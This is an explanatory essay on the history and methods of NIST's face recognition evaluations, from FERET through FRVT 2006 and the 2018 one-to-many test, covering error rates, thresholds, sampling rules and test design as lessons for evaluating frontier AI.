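# NIST's face recognition tests and what they suggest for government testing of frontier AI

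## How face recognition works and how its errors are counted

The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) is a series of tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that measures how accurately software recognises faces. NIST started the series in 2000 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), building on the FERET tests of the 1990s, and gave it its present name in 2023. Companies and a few universities submit compiled software. NIST runs it on photographs that the developers do not have and publishes the results under the developers' names. A single category can include hundreds of algorithms. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports that one company's algorithm rose from 289th place to 178th in one category of the January 2026 results.

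Agencies and buyers wanted these tests to help them decide what to buy and whether it was good enough to use. The tests may also have built measurement science, or metrology, which is the study of how to measure things so that other people can compare the results, repeat them and know how far to trust them. NIST's *Definition of Measurement Science*, a one-page handout written for manufacturing, lists performance metrics, test methods, protocols, reference materials, uncertainty analysis and the technical basis for standards among the field's products. A ranking of vendors is none of these, since it shows only who did best on one set of photos in one year. To have built measurement science, the tests must have left behind definitions and methods that still work when another laboratory tests a new algorithm.

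In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. It is easier to state what a face recognition test measures, because two photos either show the same person or they don't, so an error has a plain meaning.

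### From photo to decision

In a face recognition system, a detector first finds the face in a photo. A feature extractor, nowadays usually a neural network trained on photos labelled by identity, then turns the face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The software compares the vectors of two faces and produces a similarity score. If the score is at or above a preset threshold, the system declares a match.

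The extractor has learned which properties of a face help to tell one person from another. It holds no list of people, and in use it mostly handles faces that are new to it. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) contrasts this with face classification, where software assigns a single photo to a predefined category, such as male or female. Software that estimates age also works from one photo. Recognition always needs two, and the properties of both people affect the result. The distinction matters because people had been citing studies of software that classifies sex as evidence about face recognition, which those studies had not tested. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, NIST has since built the distinction into its programme by splitting FRVT into FRTE, for identity, and a second series for the analysis of images.

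A working installation has more parts than this, including a camera, often a check on image quality, sometimes a check for masks or other attempts at impersonation, and usually a person at the end of the process. NIST tests the steps from photo to score. These are black-box tests, in which the testers run the compiled software without inspecting how it works. Developers keep their methods secret, and the methods differ considerably. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the report on a large test of database searches, found that stored feature data ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes per face. Each developer also chooses its own scale for similarity scores, so a 0.8 from one algorithm can't be compared directly with a 0.8 from another. Testers compare algorithms by their error rates instead.

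### Verification and identification

Face recognition software does two jobs. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, a person claims an identity and the system compares a new photo with the one on record to check the claim. In identification, or one-to-many search, the system compares one photo with a database of enrolled people to find out whether the person is in it and, if so, who they are (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011, *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*).

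Closed-set identification is an easier version of identification in which everyone searched for is certain to be in the database, so the algorithm only has to determine whose face it is. It suits a cruise ship, where every passenger is enrolled. It is rare elsewhere, since some visa applicants have never had a visa and some people under arrest have never been arrested before. The 2019 search report criticises academic benchmarks for testing only closed-set identification. Such benchmarks measure how often an algorithm ranks the right person first, but not whether it can return nothing when the person is not in the database.

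### Four error rates

For verification, the tester collects two piles of scores. One comes from n pairs of photos of the same person; call these scores u₁ to uₙ. The other comes from m pairs of photos of different people, v₁ to vₘ. Let H(x) equal 1 when x is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. With the threshold set at T, the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the false match rate (FMR) are:

FNMR(T) = 1 − (1/n) Σ H(uᵢ − T)

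FMR(T) = (1/m) Σ H(vⱼ − T)

FNMR is the share of same-person scores that fall below the threshold, and FMR is the share of different-person scores that reach it.

Identification needs its own pair of error rates because a search returns a list of candidates rather than a single score. Let N be the number of people enrolled in the database.

- The false positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T), is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return at least one candidate scoring T or more.
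- The false negative identification rate, FNIR(N, R, T), is the share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to place the right person among the top R candidates with a score of at least T.

N appears in both because every extra person enrolled adds another chance of a lookalike. NIST prefers to publish miss rates rather than hit rates because they make changes in the number of failures easier to see. When the hit rate falls from 98.5% to 97%, the miss rate rises from 1.5% to 3%, so the system fails twice as many people.

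The error counts also cover photos from which an algorithm cannot extract features. NIST scores any one-to-one comparison using such a photo as zero, so a same-person pair becomes a false non-match. This also lowers the false match rate, since a score of zero never reaches the threshold. Grother and colleagues point out that a developer can hardly exploit this, because the software cannot detect whether a photo will be used in a same-person or a different-person comparison. If a search fails because the algorithm cannot extract features, it counts as a miss when the person is in the database.

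### Moving the threshold

An invented example shows how the two verification rates are related. Ten same-person comparisons give the scores 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.68, 0.61 and 0.47. Ten different-person comparisons give 0.72, 0.63, 0.55, 0.49, 0.42, 0.38, 0.33, 0.27, 0.21 and 0.12. The two sets of scores overlap, as they do in practice, where a bad photo or fifteen years of ageing can lower a same-person score and a resemblance can raise a different-person score.

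| Threshold | Same-person scores below it | FNMR | Different-person scores at or above it | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.47 | 10% | 0.72, 0.63 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.74, 0.68, 0.61, 0.47 | 40% | none | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.75 removes the two false matches but rejects three more people who are who they claim to be. No threshold removes both kinds of error here. That would require an algorithm that better separates the scores for photos of the same person from the scores for photos of different people.

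The error trade-off curve shows the FMR (horizontal axis) and FNMR (vertical axis) at every possible threshold. At the lowest threshold, the system accepts every impostor and refuses no honest user, so the curve starts at the lower right. As the threshold rises, the curve moves up and to the left, ending at the upper left, where the system refuses everybody. The invented algorithm's curve passes through a point with an FMR of 20% and an FNMR of 10%, then one with an FMR of 0% and an FNMR of 40%. A better algorithm has a curve closer to the lower left corner. NIST draws the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale, with equal space for each factor of ten, because real systems aim for false match rates from one in a hundred to one in a million.

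Curves of this kind were already a standard way to summarise diagnostic and detection systems, and face recognition adopted them. They let a buyer compare algorithms even though each developer uses its own score scale. For example, the buyer can read each algorithm's FNMR at an FMR of one in ten thousand. But an installed system nearly always uses one fixed threshold for all users and conditions, and the error rates at that threshold can differ between groups of people.

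### What an error costs

Where the threshold should sit depends on what each mistake costs and how often impostors turn up. Suppose a share q of attempts come from impostors, a false match costs A, and a false non-match costs B. The average cost per attempt is then

q · A · FMR(T) + (1 − q) · B · FNMR(T)

A tester can measure the two error rates, but the other three quantities depend on the system's operator. That is a good reason to publish the whole curve and let the operator choose a point on it.

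On a phone, a false non-match makes the owner look at the screen again, while a false match unlocks the phone for a stranger. That argues for a high threshold, though Grother and colleagues note that in some access-control settings impostors almost never try, so q is close to zero and only the false non-match rate matters much. The stakes are higher at a border gate that compares a traveller with a passport photo, where a false non-match delays an honest traveller and a false match admits someone using another person's passport. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the trade-off with a cash machine, where the bank may care most about not irritating customers, and a secure area, where keeping the wrong people out comes first.

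Unlike in most searches, almost everyone searched against a watchlist is not on it, so the correct result is nearly always an empty list. If 10,000 travellers pass through each day and one is listed, an FPIR of 0.1% produces about ten false alarms a day. Even if the system never missed a listed person, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. A false alarm may subject a traveller to questioning, detention or deportation, while a miss lets a listed person through.

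In a police search, by contrast, an investigator submits a photo from a crime scene and asks for, say, the fifty most similar faces on file, with the threshold at zero. The software returns fifty candidates whether or not the right person is among them, so FPIR is always 100% and doesn't measure the algorithm's accuracy. The search's success depends on how often the right person, if enrolled, appears on the list, and on what the human reviewer does with the list. NIST measured only the first, though it noted that reviewers also make recognition errors. A police force would therefore need to know more than the miss rate to judge how well these searches work.

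### How many comparisons a low error rate needs

The invented algorithm made no false matches at the threshold of 0.75. Nobody would conclude that it never makes any, since ten comparisons is far too few. The "rule of three" puts a number on this intuition. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set that chance to 5% and solve for p, and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the answer for large n is

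p ≈ 3/n

If a test produces no errors in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is about 3/n or less. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) gives the example of 300 independent samples without an error, which supports a rate of 1% or less. For ten trials, the exact bound is about 26%, slightly below the 30% that 3/n gives. To support a false match rate of one in a million or less, a tester would need about three million independent comparisons with no false matches.

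When errors do occur, a companion "rule of 30" applies. If a test produces at least 30 errors, we can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. For example, 30 false non-matches in 3,000 independent trials give an observed rate of 1%, so we can be 90% confident that the true rate is between 0.7% and 1.3%.

Both rules require the comparisons to be independent. Strictly, three million independent comparisons of different people would take six million people. Testers get around this by comparing everyone with everyone, so a thousand photos of a thousand people make 499,500 pairs. But those pairs share faces. One person with a very common sort of face, or one badly lit photo, can produce a cluster of errors, and a test that happens to leave that person or photo out will miss the cluster. Mansfield and Wayman warn that ten pairs of samples from each of a hundred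 people do not give the same certainty as one pair from each of a thousand. They don't advise discarding the extra comparisons, which still reduce the uncertainty, though by less than their number suggests.

For one NIST experiment in 2019, Grother and colleagues compared 442,019 photos with 441,517 others and obtained 195 billion different-person scores. Taken at face value, the 3/n limit would allow claims about error rates near one in 65 billion, even though the scores came from fewer than 900,000 photos. For this reason, Grother and colleagues caution in their report that its curves should stop somewhat above the 3/n limit.

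NIST and other biometric testers borrowed the rule from statistics. A reading list from NIST (2015) includes a 1983 medical journal article on it, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The rule also appears in an annex to the 2006 international standard for biometric testing, according to the contents list of BSI's *BS ISO IEC 19795 1 2006* (2006). This is modest evidence for the claim about measurement science, because the biometrics field worked out where the rule's assumptions fail for faces and fingerprints.

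### Technology, scenario and operational tests

An error rate also depends on the kind of test that produced it. Phillips, Martin and two colleagues at NIST described three kinds in 2000, and the field's standards have since adopted the distinction. A technology test runs algorithms on stored data. A scenario test tries a complete system, camera included, on volunteers in a setting that imitates a real use. An operational test measures one system at work in one place, with whoever walks up to it.

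NIST's face recognition series consists mainly of technology tests, which have the great advantage of being repeatable. The same software on the same photos should give the same errors every time. But the labels that mark which photos show the same person can be wrong. *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, a 2010 conference paper by Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, cites a NIST estimate of about one labelling error per thousand in government databases. If one in a thousand supposed same-person pairs shows two people, a perfect algorithm will appear to have an FNMR of 0.1%, and a worse algorithm that confuses the two people may look better on those pairs. In one evaluation, NIST cut its graphs off at 0.001 because it did not trust the labels below that.

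Scenario tests lose much of this repeatability once people are involved. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, tested a hand-shape reader in 1991 and measured both error rates at 0.2%. Two years later, both rates were 5% for a nearly identical device at the same threshold. The manufacturer asked for an explanation, and the increase was traced to one volunteer who had been experimenting privately with how to place a hand on the reader.

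Wayman and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of test measure "incommensurate quantities", so their figures shouldn't be expected to agree. This seems right, and it limits what a buyer can learn from even the best technology test. The impostors in a laboratory test are usually photos of other people, paired without any attempt at deception, whereas a real impostor may have chosen a passport because its photo looks similar. Operational tests would capture this difference if all the errors were visible. But while a border agency can count complaints from travellers wrongly stopped at a gate, it gets no such reports from impostors who get through.

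## The first tests, 1993 to 2006: FERET and the early vendor tests

The first government tests of face recognition grew out of the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) research programme, which began in September 1993. The US Defense Department's Counterdrug Technology Development Program paid for it through DARPA, the department's research agency, and the Army Research Laboratory ran it. The sponsors wanted software that could search police mug books, control access to restricted buildings, and watch airports and border crossings for particular people. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) also lists civilian uses, such as checking identity at cash machines and catching people who hold several driver's licences.

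At the time nobody could tell which algorithms were good, because each research group tested its software on its own photos, usually of fewer than fifty people. Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues (1998), in *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms*, recall that most papers reported more than 95% correct recognition. The few larger collections had a different weakness. The one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held about 7,500 photos, but every face was frontal, evenly lit and lined up by the eyes, so software tested on it never had to find the face first. NIST already offered researchers a standard database of handwriting. FERET provided a shared set of face images and added a test that the developers did not control.

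### FERET's hidden photographs

George Mason University collected the photos. Each volunteer sat for 5 to 11 pictures, including two frontal views with different expressions, and some came back months or years later. By July 1996 the collection held 14,126 photos of 1,199 people, in 1,564 sets. The programme gave 503 of those sets to developers and kept the rest hidden. This was the first use of sequestered data in face recognition testing, but the separation was incomplete. All three FERET tests drew on both portions, so developers had already seen some of the photos on which the Army scored them.

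For the first test, in August 1994, an official brought data tapes to each developer's laboratory. One tape held photos of known people (the gallery) and another held the photos to identify. The files had random names so that software could not match photos by filename. The developer had three days to run its software on its own computers while the official watched. It then had to remove the images from its computers, and the official took the results away for scoring. The main test used a gallery of 317 people. A smaller test imitated a watchlist of 25 people and used 305 photos, 204 of which showed people who were not on the list.

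The sponsors were funding five research groups and would keep only three. The results helped them choose, although the test had obvious faults. The testers had mistakenly included 180 photos in which the face was smaller than the specification allowed, and they had to remove these from the scores. By the time they decided to plot a trade-off curve, one company had already taken the test without reporting the scores that such a curve needs. They also had no estimate of how much the results would change with different photos. Some people asked about the mix of ages, races and sexes in the collection, but Phillips and colleagues set the question aside because their priority was to test on a large number of people.

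A second test, in March 1995, was meant to settle whether the two best algorithms, from MIT and the University of Southern California, were mature enough for a live demonstration system, and the testers concluded that they were. The gallery had grown to 831 people, and the number of photos taken on a different day from the gallery photo had risen from 60 to 463. Scores on those photos fell, but the test had become harder, and the testers judged that the algorithms had improved. They may well have been right, but the scores alone can't confirm it, and the same problem recurs throughout the series.

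### One matrix of scores

The third test, in September 1996, changed what the software had to return. Earlier it had returned only a list of its best matches for each photo. Phillips, Moon and colleagues (1998), in *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms*, describe the new protocol, which ran as follows:

1. The testers supplied 3,323 frontal photos as known faces and 3,816 photos as unknown ones. The second set contained the whole of the first, plus rotated and digitally altered photos.
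2. Every photo carried a random number, and the software had to treat each one as a different person, even where several showed the same face.
3. Developers had to finish training before the test began, so that the software could not adapt to the people in it.
4. The software compared every unknown photo with every known one and recorded a similarity score for each pair.
5. The testers, who held the list of true identities, did all the scoring afterwards.

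Each algorithm produced a matrix of about 12.7 million scores. The score for one pair did not depend on who else was in the set, so the testers could later select any rows and columns and get the results the algorithm would have given on that smaller database. They called these selections virtual galleries. They could use a single run to measure how accuracy changed as a database grew from 100 people to 1,000, or how much it varied between databases of the same size. They could also measure accuracy separately for photos taken on the same day and photos taken a year apart.

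For closed-set identification, the testers calculated the fraction of searches that placed the right person among the top k candidates. Plotting this fraction against k gives the cumulative match curve. In the 1994 test, MIT's algorithm put the right person first in 80% of searches and in the top ten in 87%. A police force can use the curve to see how many faces an officer must look through to have a given chance of seeing the right one.

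The same matrix also gives both verification error rates at every threshold, and so the curve that shows the trade-off between them. FERET's testers took this curve from signal detection theory, where it is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Rizvi, Phillips and Moon (1998), in *The FERET Verification Testing Protocol for Face Recognition Algorithms*, justify using a single cut-off score by the Neyman–Pearson theorem from statistics. The theorem shows that such a rule accepts as many true claims as possible for any given rate of false acceptances. This holds only if a better score always means stronger evidence that the two photos show the same person, which may not be true of a developer's scores. The curve is still a fair description of how the software performs when the theorem doesn't apply.

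In 1997 Alvin Martin, who coordinated NIST's annual speaker recognition tests, and his colleagues published another version, the detection error trade-off curve. It plots one error rate against another instead of successes against errors. The trade-off curve in the previous section has this form.

FERET contributed the matrix and the habit of recomputing results from it, which soon showed that a single ranking meant little. Phillips and colleagues divided the people into six galleries of about 200 and scored ten algorithms on each. For photos taken on the same day, the right person came first in an average of 80% to 94% of searches, depending on the gallery. For photos taken on different days, the average ranged from 24% to 69% across the five galleries that had such photos. One algorithm from the University of Maryland came third in one gallery and ninth in three others. The order also depended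 on the task. MIT's newer algorithm was clearly the best at identification in September 1996, but no algorithm led in every category of verification.

People still treated the tests as a contest. Laser Focus World's *IMAGE RECOGNITION* (1996) reported that a product called FaceIt had won a government competition between face recognition systems.

The testers believed FERET had pushed the technology forward. The best first-place score by a fully automatic algorithm on same-day photos rose from 78% with 317 people in August 1994 to 95% with 1,196 people in March 1997. But the programme also paid developers and gave them the largest collection of face photos generally available, so we can't tell from the rise how much the testing contributed. It seems easier to accept Phillips and colleagues' more modest claim that potential users took the technology more seriously once they could see independent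 test results. Those users had grown sceptical of researchers who all announced 99% accuracy.

### Rules for a fair test

In February 2000 Phillips and Martin, with their NIST colleagues Wilson and Przybocki, set out general rules for testing in *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems*. An independent group should run the test on data new to the systems. Otherwise the test measures only how well a developer can tune software to a particular set of photos. The testers should publish their procedures, results and examples of the data in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They should choose the application first, then the performance measures and the protocol, and collect the data last.

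Another rule is that a test should be neither too easy nor too hard. A test can't separate the systems if they all score near 100%, and it reveals little about what they can do if they all fail. FERET's designers had called this the "three bears problem" and handled it by choosing photos of suitable difficulty and adding harder ones as the algorithms improved.

The rule makes good sense for a research programme that has to pick the most promising approach, but it suits a buyer less well. A border agency has to know how often a gate will fail with its own travellers, and it would be excellent news if every product scored 99.9%, even though the test would not show which was best. Raising the difficulty also means that one year's scores can't be directly compared with the next year's, as happened in March 1995. If the photos stay secret, the demand for repeatability can be only partly met, because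 an outside laboratory can repeat the procedure but not the measurement.

The paper's results from FERET's last test show how much an algorithm's errors depend on the choice of photos. They give the best algorithm's errors for each kind of photo, all at a false match rate (FMR) of 2%.

| Photos compared | False non-match rate (FNMR) |
|---|---|
| Same day, same lighting | 0.4% |
| Same day, different lighting | 9% |
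| Different days | 11% |
| More than 1.5 years apart | 43% |

The early reports call the first of these rates the false alarm or false accept rate, and the second the false reject rate. The first row looks better than the last, so a developer advertising a system and a critic could each quote the row that suited them.

NIST's speaker recognition tests showed a similar pattern. With the false alarm rate held at 1%, systems wrongly rejected 7% of speakers who used the same telephone as before and 63% of those who used a different type of handset. In both fields, a change in recording conditions could reduce accuracy more than replacing a good algorithm with a mediocre one. The labels for these conditions can mislead, however. FERET's crew reassembled its lights and camera for the sessions that produced the "different-day" photos, and Phillips and Wechsler's paper attributes the extra difficulty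 of the 1995 test more to the resulting changes in lighting than to the passage of time.

### FRVT 2000: products on the market

When FERET ended in 1997, face recognition existed mainly as prototypes in universities and research laboratories, but by 2000 companies were selling it. *The Design and Implementation of the Facial Recognition Vendor Test 2000* (Blackburn, 2001) reports that government agencies kept asking FERET's sponsors which product would meet their needs, and these questions led to the first Face Recognition Vendor Test. *Evaluation Report* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001) lists the new test's sponsors as the Counterdrug Technology Development Program Office, DARPA and the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department. NIST designed the test and two Navy centres carried it out.

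Five companies took part. Their systems had 72 hours to compare 13,872 images with one another, about 192 million comparisons. The method came largely from FERET, but the testers added conditions that matter to someone installing a system, including image compression and the distance between the face and the camera. They also ran a separate usability test of the products for access control. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000* (2010) describes the comparison on stored images as a technology evaluation. Buyers could learn more from the two parts together than from FERET about whether a product would suit them.

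Blackburn warns that readers can't turn to a particular page of the report to find the best system, because no system was best for every application. Buyers had to work through a three-step method and analyse the data for their own case. This is sound advice, and it follows from FERET's shifting rankings, but it leaves much of the difficult work to the agencies that had asked for help.

Phillips later told a reporter that the best systems in 2000 reached about 98% accuracy on nearly identical images taken minutes apart, and 65% on images taken 18 months apart (Route Fifty, *Who is It?*, 2002). He gave no false match rate for either figure, so the figures show the effect of time but can't be plotted on a trade-off curve.

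### FRVT 2002: photos from visa applications

The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, required NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies. This led to the next test, FRVT 2002, which had 16 sponsors, among them the State Department, the Transportation Security Administration and government bodies from Australia and Canada. Its main results went into a report to Congress on border security. In an appendix, NIST and the Departments of Justice and State recommended using fingerprints and faces together at the nation's borders. Of the early tests, FRVT 2002 most clearly contributed to a particular public decision.

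Ten companies took part. The larger of the two tests used 121,589 photos of 37,437 people from the State Department's visa files. Each system had eleven days to compare every photo with every other, about 15 billion comparisons, or more than 15,000 a second. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2002* gives a rate of 56 a second for FERET's 1996 test. The smaller test used about 7,500 still and video images to examine changes in lighting and pose.

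With indoor photos, the best systems correctly verified about 90% of people at an FMR of 1%. With outdoor photos, even those taken on the same day, the best systems verified only about 50%. Accuracy fell by roughly five percentage points for each year between the two photos. Video offered little advantage over still images. Three-dimensional face models, which software can use to turn a face towards the camera, improved results.

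The visa collection was large enough to show how accuracy depends on the number of people enrolled. In closed-set searches, the best system put the right person first 85% of the time with 800 people in the database, 83% with 1,600 and 73% with 37,437. Its accuracy fell by two or three percentage points each time the database doubled. A system that looks adequate in a pilot with a few hundred people will therefore do worse when an agency enrols everyone, but the decline is gradual enough to plan for.

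Results were worse for watchlists, which require open-set identification because the person searched for may not be enrolled. The testers reported a detection and identification rate, which is 1 − FNIR(N, 1, T) in the previous section's terms, and a false alarm rate, which is FPIR(N, T). With the false alarm rate held at 1%, the best system found 77% of listed people when the list had 25 names and 69% when it had 300. At that setting, an airport that screened 10,000 unlisted travellers a day would have had about a hundred false alarms a day and, even with the shorter list, would have missed about a quarter of the listed people it screened.

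FRVT 2002 was also the first test in the series to analyse results by sex and age. The leading systems' identification rates were six to nine percentage points higher for men than for women. They also identified older people more often than younger ones, with an average of 62% for people aged 18 to 22 and 74% for those aged 38 to 42. Nearly everyone in the visa photos was born in Mexico, so the test could not compare people by race or place of birth. These figures cover only failures to find the right person, and don't show whether false matches were more common for some groups, which NIST examined in its 2019 report.

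#### Measuring the uncertainty

FERET had shown that scores change with the people in the gallery, and FRVT 2002 made this a routine measurement. The testers formed twelve galleries of 3,000 different people each and set one threshold for all of them. They calculated both error rates for each gallery and drew an ellipse around the twelve results, extending two standard deviations along each axis. The ellipse showed buyers how far the rates might move if the same product were used at another site with the same threshold. Phillips and colleagues explain in their 2011 account of the protocol that adding more galleries would locate the ellipse more precisely but would not shrink it, because the variation comes from real differences between people.

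The scoring software also had to deal with ties. If ties were always resolved in the algorithm's favour, an algorithm that gave every pair of photos the same score would rank the right person first in every search, even though it couldn't tell people apart. FRVT 2002 instead gave tied candidates the average of their best and worst possible ranks.

A further innovation raised a problem for the FERET matrix. Normalisation adjusts the scores for a photo after the software has compared it with the whole gallery. One simple version is

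ŝᵢ = (sᵢ − mean of all s) / (standard deviation of all s)

where sᵢ is the photo's score against person i. A blurred photo may resemble everybody a little, and the adjustment removes that general resemblance so that one unusually high score stands out. It improved accuracy. But a normalised score depends on who else is in the gallery, so the testers can no longer pick out rows and columns freely. They have to normalise again for each virtual gallery. Nor is verification then quite a comparison of two photos, as Phillips and colleagues point out, since the system needs a gallery of other people to check one person's claim.

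NIST also wrote a standard format for describing test data and a package of scoring routines, called the HumanID Evaluation Framework. The developers generalized FERET's protocol to cover other biometrics. Cover Pages, a website on data standards, quotes NIST as saying that poor documentation often prevented people from repeating biometric tests. By January 2003, NIST had used the framework in an internal test of fingerprint software. This reuse supports the claim about measurement science better than any of the accuracy figures do, because a method that began with face recognition also worked on a different technology.

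Research on the uncertainty itself followed. Micheals and Boult (2004), in *Is the Urn Well-Mixed?*, examine what happens when testers wrongly treat grouped data, such as several photos of each person, as independent. For data that count only as right or wrong, they show that

variance (fixed groups) ≤ variance (independent samples) ≤ variance (randomly chosen groups)

With fixed groups, every repetition of the test uses the same people, while with randomly chosen groups, each repetition draws new ones. The paper proposes that testers assume one of these designs, calculate the expected variance from a single trial, and compare it with the variance they observe over repeated trials. If the two differ, the assumption is wrong. The formulas build on survey sampling, but using them to detect a mistaken assumption about a biometric test is new. The method needs many repetitions, which are easy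 to run when a large matrix of scores is already on disk and hard when every trial requires new volunteers.

### FRVT 2006: the software comes to NIST

FERET's testers took their images to the developers' laboratories. For FRVT 2006, the developers instead sent compiled programs to NIST, which ran them on its own servers with no internet connection. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*, by Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, calls this the main change to the earlier protocols. Because NIST ran the programs itself, they all used the same hardware and the test photos stayed in the government's hands. Each program had to be able to compare all pairs in a set of 16,028 images within 72 hours of processor time, or about a thousand comparisons a second. NIST still runs developers' software itself in the continuous tests it began in 2017.

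Several US agencies sponsored FRVT 2006 as an independent check on the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a separate development project that ran from May 2004 to March 2006. The project aimed to cut the error rates of FRVT 2002 by a factor of ten. Its target was an FNMR of 2% at an FMR of 0.1% for frontal photos in controlled lighting. The Grand Challenge had given developers photos, so the testers excluded everyone who appeared in them. This was a stronger safeguard than hiding different photos of the same people, as FERET had sometimes done. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* reports submissions from 22 organisations in ten countries.

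The test used three collections of frontal photos. Those from the University of Notre Dame and Sandia National Laboratories were large and sharp, with about 400 and 350 pixels between the eyes in controlled lighting. The third collection was the State Department photos from 2002, which were heavily compressed and had about 75 pixels between the eyes. Four algorithms met the 2% target on the Notre Dame photos, and the best reached about 1%. The best result on the Sandia photos was just above 2%. When one photo of each pair was taken in uncontrolled lighting, the best algorithms failed to match 10% to 15% of same-person pairs.

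Toshiba's program was the most accurate on the visa photos at this FMR, but on at least one other collection its errors were too high to fit on the report's chart. If the test had used only visa photos, Toshiba would have looked like the clear leader.

Phillips and colleagues chose an FMR of 0.1% because of the sampling rules described in the previous section. The smaller experiments involved about 300 people and 750,000 different-person comparisons. At an FMR of one in 100,000, the testers could expect only about seven false matches. At one in 10,000 they could expect about seventy, which would satisfy the rule of 30 if the comparisons were independent. But each person contributed thousands of scores, so the testers judged seventy too few for a definite comparison and reported the results at one in 1,000. That was a careful decision, though it left open how the software would perform at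 the much stricter settings that large systems use.

The test was less realistic than its predecessor in one respect. The testers again divided each collection into smaller galleries to show how results varied, but this time they reset the threshold for each gallery to keep the FMR at 0.1%. An operator who installs the same system at a dozen sites usually can't do this, so the reported spread omits one source of variation that the 2002 ellipses included.

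#### Algorithms against students

FRVT 2006 was the first test in the series to compare software with people. The testers chose 80 pairs of faces, half of them showing the same person, from roughly ten million pairs in the Sandia experiment on uncontrolled lighting. The chosen pairs were moderately difficult, meaning that three to five of eight algorithms had got them wrong. Twenty-six undergraduates at the University of Texas at Dallas saw each pair for two seconds and rated it on a five-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to the same person to certain that they did not. The testers drew trade-off curves for the students and for seven algorithms on the same pairs.

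One algorithm, from Tsinghua University, did better than the students throughout, and two others were about equal to them. At an FMR of 5%, six of the seven matched or beat the students. The paper's abstract says that the best algorithms were more accurate than humans on unfamiliar faces, which is a generous reading of a result that depends mainly on one program. The testers also controlled how hard the pairs were for algorithms but not for people, so the experiment doesn't show who would do better on ordinary pairs. The lowest FMR at which they had a result for the students was 5%, fifty times the rate used in the rest of the test, and the students were not trained examiners.

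### How far the error rate fell

NIST's published milestones trace the best FNMR at a fixed FMR of 0.1% over thirteen years.

| Year | FNMR | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 79% | FERET volunteers |
| 1997 | 54% | FERET volunteers |
| 2002 | 20% | Visa applicants, about 75 pixels between the eyes |
| 2006 | 1% | Notre Dame volunteers, about 400 pixels between the eyes |

This is a nearly eightyfold fall. Phillips and colleagues later wrote of a fall of three orders of magnitude over twenty years under studio conditions. Since an error rate can't start above 100%, a thousandfold fall must end at 0.1% or lower, but they report only that the best systems had got below 1% at this FMR.

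Even at a constant FMR, the error rates are hard to compare. The first FERET test took place in 1994, so the 1993 figure must be a later measurement of an older method, which had to be given the position of the eyes. Between 1997 and 2002 the tests switched from photos of volunteers in a makeshift studio to photos of visa applicants, and nobody measured how much of the improvement came from that change. Between 2002 and 2006 the photos became much sharper, and the time between photos of the same person fell from as much as three years in the visa files to at most eight months at Notre Dame. The Notre Dame volunteers were mostly young and mostly women, groups that had been harder to identify in 2002, so the low error rate there is probably due in large part to the quality of the photos.

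The 2002 and 2006 results on visa photos can be compared directly, because FRVT 2006 reused those photos and the same twelve galleries of 3,000 people. The best FNMR on them fell from about 20% in 2002 to between 2.4% and 2.7% in 2006, roughly an eightfold improvement. Toshiba's program achieved the 2006 result but did poorly on other collections. The next four algorithms had an FNMR of around 5%, so the improvement was about fourfold for software that also worked well on other collections.

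## The 2018 one-to-many test: searching 12 million people

The steep fall in error rates up to 2006 was in verification. But the largest market for face recognition is in searching databases. Agencies may search them to find duplicate passports, a banned driver applying under another name, or a suspect photographed at a crime scene. In February 2018 NIST restarted its one-to-many tests to measure how well new software did this job. By then developers had replaced their older methods with deep convolutional neural networks, which are well suited to images.

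Public benchmarks were a poor guide to the new software. Labeled Faces in the Wild used an easy one-to-one task and allowed a very high false match rate (FMR). MegaFace, a larger benchmark, tested only closed-set searches, in which the person searched for is always in the database. NIST objects that a developer who knows there is always a match can game the test. Agencies that check for duplicate licences need software that can search tens of millions of faces and usually return no match.

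### How NIST ran the test

Each developer could submit up to seven algorithms, free of charge, in three rounds that began in February, June and October 2018. NIST gave the developers technical feedback between rounds. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reported results for the 127 algorithms in the first two rounds, and *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) added 76 from the third. The 203 algorithms came from 51 companies and one university, so the test covered most of the industry but very little of academia.

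Each algorithm was submitted as a compiled library with the same programming interface. NIST's program called each library's functions to convert photos into stored features, build a database, and search it, returning a list of candidates with scores. Like most customers, NIST used the software without training or modifying it.

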